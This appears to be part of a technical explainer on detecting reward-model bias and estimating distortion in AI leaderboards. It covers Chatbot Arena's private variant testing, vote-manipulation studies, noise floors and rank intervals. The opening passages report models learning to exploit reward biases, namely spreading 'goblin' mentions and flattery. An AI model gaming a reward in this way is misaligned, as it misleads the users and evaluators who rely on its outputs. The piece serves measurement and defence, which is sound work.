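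The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy personality, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's outputs also became training examples for later models, which made the mentions even more common. An audit that scored only Nerdy responses would have missed this spread.

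### What to measure before and during training

Before training, the developer should run the double-rewrite test on answers from the model they plan to train, because t depends on how often that model uses the feature. They should report results by type of prompt as well as on average, and have people judge a sample of the pairs. *DynaCF* (2026) edits the surface features of the preferred answer in a pair and records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips. This is a useful extra measure because a half-point change matters much more when the original gap was 0.3 than when it was 3.

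Best-of-N sampling can preview the effects of training with little compute. The developer can generate 64 answers to each prompt once, then find which one the reward model scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. If flattery rises with N, training on the same reward will probably increase it too. If a separate measure of quality starts to fall as N grows, the reward model isn't safe to optimize that far. That measure shouldn't be another judge with the same preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

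During training, the developer should track the share of answers with each feature on a fixed set of prompts, including prompts to which the reward doesn't apply. Comparing the words in high- and low-reward answers to the same prompt also helps, because it can reveal biases nobody would have suspected, such as a preference for answers that mention goblins.

Every feature needs retesting after any correction. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples that penalised the exaggerated features, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case where training a model to exploit only length or only sycophancy also made it worse on the other.

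It also matters when a loophole is found. OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblins to their source, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

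## Estimating distortion in rankings built from votes

Developers can use best-of-N selection on whole models as well as on single answers. A developer enters several versions of a model in an arena under code names, lets people vote, and publishes only the version with the highest score. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores has usually been raised by it, so the published score tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good.

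In 2025 this loophole led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena. Critics estimated the possible gain at up to 100 points, while the site's operators estimated it at about 11. Both figures come from simulations, and a short calculation explains most of the difference.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that several large developers were testing many unreleased variants on the site and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete there. To count the private variants, the researchers collected 5,864 pairs of anonymous answers between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. The counts are approximate because they rely on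 the models' answers about themselves and miss any variant that never came up. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

To estimate how much the selection helped, Singh and colleagues first simulated a developer keeping the best of several variants whose scores averaged 1200. The body of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. They also submitted their own models to the real arena.

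| Models submitted | Scores | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 and 1052 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 and 1059 | 38 | 9 |

The margins of error on these scores are roughly 20 to 27 points. If they are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, so chance could easily explain the first result. A gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about one time in 35, so the two versions of the larger model probably did differ, although Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they obtained.

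Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that nothing suggested a real difference between them. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

### How much luck adds

The size of the error depends on the number of votes. When two equal models meet, each vote carries 0.25 units of Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation narrows an estimate. After n votes, the standard error of a model's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula is therefore 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n. One unit of strength is 400/ln 10, or 173.7, arena points, which gives

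standard error = 347.4 / √n.

With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. Now suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and their errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best score exceeds the true one by

luck = m_N × standard error,

where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested (N) | m_N | Luck after 1,000 votes each | Luck after 3,000 votes each |
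|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own simulation, which started from real arena data, gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case because it replaces m_N with its upper bound, √(2 ln N). Both estimates assume identical variants, and the 14 points calculated above falls between them. Ties may be one reason that Arena's figure is lower than 14. The formula assumes that every vote picks a winner, and counting ties as half a win makes scores less noisy.

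A few points can move a model several places, although Arena calls the effect minimal. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a gain of 11 points would move a model up about four places.

Hays and colleagues simulated a related tactic, in which a developer openly enters identical copies of a model and benefits from whichever ranks highest. They treated the arena's January 2026 scores as the true ones and generated new votes from them. Adding a single copy moved some models up at least seven places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as the coding leaderboard, and for models with many close rivals.

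### How quickly the luck fades

Arena also argues that the advantage disappears as people keep voting after a model's release. How fast this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If the published score pools n test votes with f fresh ones, the remaining luck is roughly

luck × n / (n + f).

In response to the criticism, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel. For a model with 3,000 test votes, 60% of the advantage from luck would remain when Arena removed the provisional label, or about 9 of the original 14 points. Reducing this to 1.4 points would take 27,000 fresh votes. If Arena left the test votes out of the public score, as Hays and colleagues recommend, the advantage from luck would be zero from the start.

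An analyst could also measure the inflation directly by scoring the chosen variant once on its test votes and once on its fresh votes, then averaging the difference over many releases. Outsiders can't do this because the arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, as Singh and colleagues found.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks, where top-ranked models also tend to have been lucky. It splits each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranks the models on one half and scores them on the other, and repeats this 200 times. A correction that resamples the tasks removed most of the leaders' excess score.

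When the number of hidden variants is unknown, an analyst can estimate how many would explain a lead. With 3,000 votes per variant, picking the highest-scoring of about 11 equally good variants gives an average lead of 10 points over an equally good rival that entered once. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) presents a more careful version of this test and applies it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses benchmarks instead of votes. The evidence for one first-place model's advantage would hold up if the model had been picked from 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar the variants were, but not if it had been picked from 27.

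Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, so one of them is less likely to get a high score by luck. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 similar variants can have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity probably reduces the effect less in an arena, where each variant receives its own prompts and votes.

### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test 50 identical models. Their variants usually differ in training data or settings, so choosing the best score also tends to choose a better model. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and σ_e the standard error from voting. The chosen variant's published score then exceeds the average variant's true score by

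total gain = m_N × √(σ_t² + σ_e²).

A share σ_e²/(σ_t² + σ_e²) of this gain is luck, and the rest is a real difference between the variants. The table below shows results for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of true scores (σ_t) | Total gain | Luck | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

As the variants become more different, the total gain grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because a truly better variant can win without errors in its favor. For the case in the last row, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a gain of about 56 points, while the table gives 47 because it uses the exact m_N. With either figure, more than nine tenths of the gain comes from a better model.

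The assumed spread in skill among variants explains most of the gap between the two sides. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, objects that the critics' result depends entirely on the variance they chose. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the best and worst of the ten would typically be 200 points apart. That seems far too wide for finished candidates from one developer, and a standard deviation of 20 is more plausible. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B implies about 24 after allowing for noise, though one pair is very little evidence.

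Arena says that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. For a buyer, this is a good defence if the variant on the leaderboard is the one on sale and is better in ways the buyer values. Singh and colleagues say the arena didn't guarantee that the two variants were the same. Selecting on votes can also favour a variant that only writes longer or better-formatted answers, and new votes won't necessarily remove that advantage, because new voters may share the same tastes.

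### What remains is a dispute about fairness

Even if the whole gain came from a better model, the ranking could still mislead someone comparing developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly better on average than the other. The weaker family came out ahead when its developer could test several variants and the stronger family's developer submitted only one. A buyer would still be right to choose the top model, but an investor would be wrong to conclude that its developer trains better models on average.

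The two sides disagree about who had the option of testing many variants privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test many variants. Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Perhaps the option was open to every developer in principle, but a few large companies used it most.

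They also dispute access to data, since a developer whose models appear more often sees more of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9% of the data. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

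Arena confirms that it shows the best models more often, to improve the experience for users, it says. Whether this distorts the ranking depends on how much the extra data helps. To find out, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

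| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's widely quoted gain of 112%. Arena fairly objects that this doesn't show a 112% gain in the arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, not by human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that arena data can help a model on arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

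Comparing against the version with no arena data probably overstates the advantage of unequal access, because the arena publishes some of its data and most developers can use it. Raising the share of arena data from 30% to 70% increased the win rate by only 7.2 points. To measure the effect on the ranking itself, someone would have to enter all three versions in the arena and collect human votes.

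### How far manipulation could move a model

Private testing involves honest votes, but in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied what could happen if people deliberately tried to promote a model. They added manipulated data to a public set of about 100,000 arena votes on 55 models and recalculated the ranking.

| Type of manipulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Votes chosen to help one model | 20 places |
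| Prompts on subjects or in languages that suit the model | 15 places |
| Extra copies of other models that make rivals look worse | 15 places |
| Extra copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

The manipulators could add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data set. With the most effective voting strategy, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places. Fewer than 2,000 votes could raise many models two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

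These results and the earlier finding that three reversed votes could change first place measure exploitability. They are not evidence that anyone has cast such votes. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to manipulate a live leaderboard, and their main results assume that manipulators can recognise the anonymous models. They also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. The arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so adding a tenth more would take about 500,000.

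To estimate how much manipulation has distorted the current ranking, the arena would have to look for signs of manipulation in its voting records. One sign would be an account whose votes nearly always help the same model, even when that model isn't one of the two on the screen. The arena could then remove the suspect votes and refit the scores. As with biased judges in skating, this method would miss any manipulation that looked like honest voting.

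### Whether existing rankings depend on which models are present

Fleisig and colleagues also ran a test that does bear on existing rankings. Ideally, the order of two models wouldn't depend on whether a third is in the arena, but it can, because one number per model can't capture every pattern of wins. Suppose voters compare three invented models, with 100 votes per pair. They prefer Oak to Pine by 52 to 48, Oak to Willow by 60 to 40, and Pine to Willow by 80 to 20. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks models by total wins, so Pine comes first with 128 wins to Oak's 112. Without Willow, Oak comes first.

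To look for this in the real data, Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and refitted the scores. They compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full data. The presence of one family shifted some models by up to four places. These shifts are much smaller than the gains from deliberate manipulation, but they were already in the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues also found that the presence of just one other model raised 42% of the models by at least one place.

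Removing a family or a model also removes its votes, which would reorder some of the remaining models by chance. Fleisig and colleagues therefore removed the same number of votes at random and compared the results. Random removal could explain some, but not all, of the family effects. For 38% of the models, including or removing a single other model gave a bigger boost than random removal did. They report the same two percentages for a separate result, the shares of models that two voting strategies could raise by more than ten places.

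The 38% probably overstates how many models were really affected, because the comparison used only five random removals. Even if the other model made no special difference, its effect would be larger than all five random ones about one time in six, ignoring ties. Each model could also be moved by any of dozens of others, and the largest of many effects is likely to be partly luck, like the best score among many private variants. A stronger test would use hundreds of random removals and pick out the largest effect in the same way.

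Even if a model's rank does depend on which other models are entered, that wouldn't prove anyone had exploited the dependence. Developers enter new models for ordinary reasons, and the votes those models attract are real information. But it does mean that a model can move a few positions without changing.

Retiring models can have a similar effect when users' prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. They also simulated a ranking of four invented models, and the final order changed when one retired halfway through and the prompts shifted to a different kind of task. They chose the win rates, so the simulation shows only that such a change is possible. An analyst could check the real effect by refitting the current models' scores using only recent votes.

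Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. At their preferred setting, it reduced the largest gain from adding copies of other models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The defence also changed the ranking when nobody was manipulating it. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without the defence was 0.946, so it would reverse the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models.

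## Telling a real reordering from noise

If a ranking changes after an evaluator closes a loophole and reruns the benchmark, the loophole may not be the cause. Rankings can also change between two runs of a benchmark with no loophole. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

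This happened even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next word. But small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests can change a word early in a run, and the agent then works through the task differently.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of reordering to expect from chance alone. To find it, the evaluator runs the test twice with the loophole in the same state, then calculates the same rank measure used to compare open and closed runs. If two open runs agree with a tau of 0.80, and an open run and a closed run agree with a tau of 0.78, closing the loophole had no visible effect on the order. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from one unchanged model.

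An evaluator who can't afford reruns can estimate the floor. Suppose one model is truly g points better than another, and the difference between their scores in a single run has a standard error of s. The chance that two runs put them in opposite orders is

2Φ(g/s)(1 − Φ(g/s)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This is 50% for equal models, 27% when the gap is one standard error, and 4% when it is two. Adding up these chances for all the pairs gives the expected number of reversals.

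There is a useful rule for s in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score:

s ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the score and N the number of tasks. For a model scoring 33% on SWE-bench Verified, that is 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' results are consistent with this. One model scored 31% in one harness and 34% in another, with standard deviations between runs of 1.0 and 1.5 points. The difference between two models that varied this much would have a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.1 points.

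Wang's rule covers two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from the benchmark using one set of questions rather than another equally good one. Rerunning the same tasks measures only prediction noise, which is enough to tell whether a loophole changed the order on those tasks. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at similar tasks has to allow for data noise too.

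### A paired bootstrap over tasks

The bootstrap estimates both kinds of noise by treating the benchmark's tasks as a population to sample from. It needs a result for every entrant on every task, both with the loophole open and with it closed.

1. Draw N tasks at random from the benchmark's N, putting each back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take every entrant's results on the drawn tasks, in both conditions. Using the same draw for everyone makes the bootstrap paired, so an easy draw raises all the scores together.
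3. Recalculate each entrant's inflation (its open score minus its closed score), its rank in each condition and its change in rank. Then calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. For each quantity, the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is its interval.

The analyst should average repeated runs of a task and keep them together when resampling. Related tasks should also stay together, because they don't provide independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions, not individual paraphrases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters.

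The whole interval for tau may lie below 1 even if the loophole did nothing, because tau can't exceed 1 and each draw adds noise to scores that are already noisy. The analyst therefore has to compare the observed tau with the tau that noise alone would produce.

With only one run in each condition, the analyst can estimate the floor by shuffling. For each entrant and task, the analyst swaps the open and closed results with a 50% chance, then recalculates tau, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. If the loophole had no effect, the swapped data are as plausible as the real data, so a tau lower than 95% of the shuffled ones is evidence of a real reordering. If the loophole raised everyone's score, the shuffling treats some of that effect as chance, which makes the floor slightly too noisy and the test more likely to miss a real reordering.

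### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the order

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when the 95% intervals that leaderboards often print beside them overlap, though readers tend to treat such models as tied. If each score has a standard error of e, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92e. For independent scores, a gap of 2.77e is significant, because the standard error of the difference is √2 × e. When both models attempt the same tasks, Wang's rule lowers the threshold to about 1.96e, half the gap needed to separate the intervals.

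On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Two models' confidence intervals would stop overlapping at a gap of about 15 points, but Wang calculates that 11 points is enough to tell the models apart in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator averages many answers to each problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

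*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) compares schools using intervals shortened so that two schools differ significantly when their intervals don't overlap. With equal standard errors, each interval extends 1.39 standard errors either side of the score. Even with these shorter intervals, about two thirds of the possible comparisons among 75 schools and colleges showed no clear difference.

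These shorter intervals suit parents choosing between two local schools. Someone searching a whole table for differences needs a stricter standard. Eighteen entrants make 153 pairs, and if all 18 were equally good, about eight pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about pairs of models held up only when the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

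A single interval per model can't be right for every comparison. Two versions of the same model tend to fail the same tasks, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than the difference between either version's score and an unrelated model's.

### Intervals for ranks

An analyst can also put an interval around a rank. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) gives the simplest method. The analyst draws a plausible true success rate for each clinic from a normal distribution centred on its observed rate, ranks the draws, and repeats. In the paper's example, clinics A, B and C have observed rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, and C's rate is the least certain. C came first in 70% of 10,000 repetitions, B in 21% and A in 9%.

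They applied this to 52 British clinics. A clinic in the middle of the table, with 1,315 treatments, could have ranked anywhere from 15th to 36th from the bottom. Another clinic dropped 22 places between two years, though the 4.2-point fall in its birth rate was not significant.

This method can make the published order look more certain than it is, because each draw starts from the observed score as if it were the true score. When entrants are nearly tied, luck has probably raised the leader's observed score, and every draw includes that increase.

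Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build intervals from differences between entrants instead. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, explain the steps for one entrant, j:

1. Calculate the difference between j's score and each rival's, with its standard error.
2. Widen the intervals for these differences until there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true values. Simulation gives the right width.
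3. Count the rivals whose intervals put them clearly above j (call this a) and those clearly below (b).
4. With p entrants, j's rank lies between a + 1 and p − b.

The intervals have to be even wider to cover every entrant's rank at once. A related method lists every entrant that could plausibly be in the top k.

Some rankings pass this test. According to the research brief of the same title (2022) from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the order of countries in the PISA school tests holds up well. The ranking of Seattle-area neighbourhoods by upward mobility is much less certain. A programme there helped poor families move to neighbourhoods in the top third, but 395 of the area's 397 census tracts could plausibly have been in that third.

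### Cursor's 18 settings

Cursor's comparison of its standard and strict harnesses on SWE-bench Multilingual included 18 settings of six models, where a setting is a model at a given level of reasoning effort. The places below are based on the scores Jain gives.

| Setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Place, standard to strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 1 to 1 |
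| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86% | 80.67% | 2 to 2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 3 to 3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.74% | 78.60% | 4 to 5 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | 5 to 4 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.87% | 77.84% | 6 to 6 |
| Opus 4.7 (high) | 81.42% | 77.75% | 7 to 7 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 8 to 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 9 to 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 10 to 11 |
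| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 11 to 13 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33% | 75.72% | 12 to 9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 77.30% | 74.70% | 13 to 12 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 76.80% | 73.30% | 14 to 16 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 15 to 8 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11% | 75.22% | 16 to 10 |
| Opus 4.7 (low) | 75.89% | 72.64% | 17 to 17 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 18 to 15 |

Closing the leaks reverses 30 of the 153 pairs, so tau is (123 − 30)/153, or about 0.61. The same seven settings stay on top, though two of them trade places. Composer 2.5 falls from 9th to last and accounts for nine of the reversals. Without Composer 2.5, tau would be 0.69.

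The benchmark has 300 tasks from 42 software projects, according to its creator, Kabir. At a score of 77%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/300), or 2.4 points, for one run per task. Jain doesn't give the number of runs, but the scores are probably averages over several, since 91.16% of 300 is 273.5 tasks and a single run would give a whole number. The true standard error may therefore be smaller.

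With a standard error of 2.4 points, a difference has to exceed about 4.7 points to be significant. Five settings lost more than that: Opus 4.8 at max, xhigh and low, Opus 4.7 at xhigh, and Composer. But none of the 30 reversals is significant. One is the swap in the top seven, where the gap was under a point in both harnesses. The other 29 are among the bottom eleven settings, which span only 4.2 points in the standard harness and 4.5 in the strict one. If averaging had halved the standard error to 1.2 points, three reversals would be significant in both harnesses: those between Composer and the two Opus 4.6 settings, and between Composer and GPT-5.5 at medium.

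The noise floor is just as sensitive to the number of runs. The results below come from applying the formula to all 153 pairs, with the strict scores taken as the truth.

| Standard error of a difference | Expected chance reversals | Tau at the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points (single runs) | 33 | 0.57 |
| 1.2 points | 17 or 18 | 0.77 |

If these were single runs, the 30 observed reversals would be no more than chance produces, but with half the noise they would be many more. Both estimates of chance reversals are approximate. The estimate in the first row is somewhat too high because the 2.4 points include some data noise, which reruns of the same tasks share. But noise in the strict scores pushes both estimates down, because it probably makes those scores more spread out than the true ones.

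The evidence that the inflation was uneven is stronger. The five Opus 4.8 settings lost 6.1 points on average and the two Opus 4.6 settings lost 0.6, a difference of 5.5 points with a standard error of about 2. Cursor's SWE-bench Pro results were also uneven, and Opus 4.6 again lost the least. The loophole therefore almost certainly helped some models more than others, but this table can't show exactly which places it changed. Several more runs of Composer and Opus 4.6 in both harnesses would be a cheap test of the largest moves.

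### Which measure to use

| Measure | Result for Cursor's table | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Change of winner | None | Buying the top model |
| Top-k membership | Top seven unchanged, three of the top ten replaced | Making a shortlist |
| Largest move | Composer falls nine places | Checking whether the ranking badly misplaces any entrant |
| Kendall's tau | 0.61 | Using the whole order, for example to compare benchmarks |

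Each measure needs its own noise floor. With so many close scores, some setting will move several places by chance, so an analyst should compare Composer's nine-place move with the largest move between two honest runs. Chance can also produce a result of no change. The seventh setting leads the eighth by 1.9 points in the standard harness and 1.7 in the strict one, both less than the single-run standard error, so another run could easily change the top seven.

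Checking only whether the winner changes misses changes in the size of the lead. Opus 4.8 at max beats the best Opus 4.7 setting by 6.4 points in the standard harness but only 1.6 in the strict one. That difference matters to a buyer deciding whether to pay extra for Opus 4.8.

### How few votes could change an arena's order

Nobody can easily rerun an arena with the same voters, but analysts can calculate how few votes would have to change to alter the ranking. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate the effect of each vote without refitting the scores every time. Give each vote n a weight w_n, normally 1. As the weight changes, the models' strengths θ change at the rate

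∂θ/∂w_n = −H⁻¹g_n.

Here g_n measures how strongly the vote pulls on the strengths, and H is the curvature of the total fitting error, which grows as votes accumulate. The pull is largest for upsets. If a model with a 95% chance of winning a battle loses, the pull is 0.95, compared with 0.05 if it wins. The analyst picks the votes that contribute most to the leader's advantage, removes or reverses them, and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

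| Data set | Votes or games | Removals to change first place | Reversals to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

The true minimum may be lower, because the search can miss a smaller set. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, needed to remove only two votes from the same arena data. In those votes, the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-Bench is probably sturdier because it ranked only six models and experts judged their answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

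Simple arithmetic shows why removing so few votes can reverse a ranking. If two equal models have met n times, the standard error of the gap between their strengths is 2/√n, and removing one vote shifts the gap by about 2/n. Shifting the gap by one standard error therefore takes about √n removals, which is 50 votes out of 2,500 (2%) but 1,000 out of a million (0.1%), so a tiny percentage isn't alarming in itself. When a handful of removals can reverse a lead, the lead was much smaller than its standard error, and the two models were effectively tied. Huang and colleagues similarly say that such sensitivity often indicates a weak signal relative to the noise.

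A ranking is harder to change if one model counts as ahead of another only when their intervals don't overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted the changes needed to move a model above its neighbour with and without this requirement. At the places they tested, mostly below the top, meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average. On the arena data, reversing one vote swapped 22nd and 23rd place, but separating their intervals in the new order took 12 reversed votes.

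By comparison, thirty randomly chosen reversals barely moved tau. A few careless voters are therefore unlikely to disturb the whole order, though they could still swap two models that are nearly tied.

Fragility is not evidence that a loophole has distorted a ranking. The basketball ranking is fragile too, and two strong teams can be close without any loophole. A sturdy ranking can also be badly distorted. If most voters prefer long answers, that preference affects thousands of votes, and dropping a few dozen won't remove its effect.

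The worst-case count is most useful alongside an audit of the votes. If an audit finds ten suspect votes, removing them is very unlikely to change first place on MT-Bench, where the search had to remove 92 votes to change it. On the arena sample, removing ten votes could change first place, so the analyst would have to refit the scores without them to check.

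## Deciding whether to fix, adjust or leave the ranking alone

After allowing for noise, an analyst often ends up with a probability, such as a 15% chance that the runner-up would have come first without the loophole. Whether 15% is too high depends on who uses the ranking and how much a wrong choice would harm them.

### Pricing the wrong choice

Suppose a company wants to buy one coding model for a year. After correcting for a loophole, its analyst estimates that the published leader is 2 points better than the runner-up, with a standard error of 1.93 points. If the error follows a normal distribution, there is a 15% chance that the runner-up is the better model.

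In those cases the runner-up is better by only about 1 point on average, because reversals are most likely when two models are close. Buying the leader therefore has an expected loss of 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points. If each point saves the company $200,000 a year in engineers' time, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. If the company could discover its mistake and switch after a month, the expected loss would be a twelfth of that, or $2,500.

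The company should pay at most $30,000 to be certain which model is better, but a rerun doesn't provide certainty. Let m be the estimated lead, s its standard error, and e the standard error of the lead as measured in a new run with the loophole closed. The company already has some evidence for the leader, so it should switch only if the runner-up wins the rerun by more than

m × (e/s)².

The expected gain from the rerun, in points, is

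u × [φ(m/u) − (m/u)(1 − Φ(m/u))], with u = s²/√(s² + e²),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of it below a given value. Suppose a rerun with a standard error of 2 points costs $10,000. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

| Standard error of the rerun | Margin by which the runner-up must win | Chance of that | Value of the rerun | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
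| 2 points | 2.1 points | 7% | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 12% | $21,000 | $40,000 |
| None (perfect test) | Any | 15% | $30,000 | Not available |

Neither rerun is worth its cost, so the company should buy the published leader, even though $10,000 is less than the expected loss of $30,000. If each point were worth $500,000, the cheaper rerun would be worth about $20,000, and the company should pay for it.

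The company should write down the 2.1-point rule before the rerun. Otherwise an analyst who prefers the runner-up could treat its 1-point win as decisive, and one who prefers the leader could ask for another rerun after it loses by 3 points.

A leaderboard's operator can have good reason to fix a loophole that every individual user should ignore. Suppose 100 smaller companies use the leaderboard for the same choice, and a point is worth $20,000 to each. The $10,000 rerun would be worth only $800 to each company, so none would pay for it, but it would be worth $80,000 to them together.

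### Clarivate's standing threshold

An operator with many users can't assess the effect on each user's decision separately, so it needs a general rule. Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026) puts the company's task at 22,643 journals in 254 categories. Clarivate's rule for self-citation depends partly on rank distortion, the percentage shift in a journal's rank when its self-citations are counted.

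Clarivate doesn't publish its exact thresholds for suppressing (withholding) a journal's impact factor. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, inferred them in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, from the journals suppressed between 2013 and 2015. Every journal suppressed for self-citation had supplied at least 50% of the citations that counted towards its own impact factor. The shift in rank was at least 20% for all of them except *Foundations of Science*, which had 69% self-citations and a shift of 13%. Davis plotted only suppressed journals, so his data don't show that every journal above both levels lost its impact factor.

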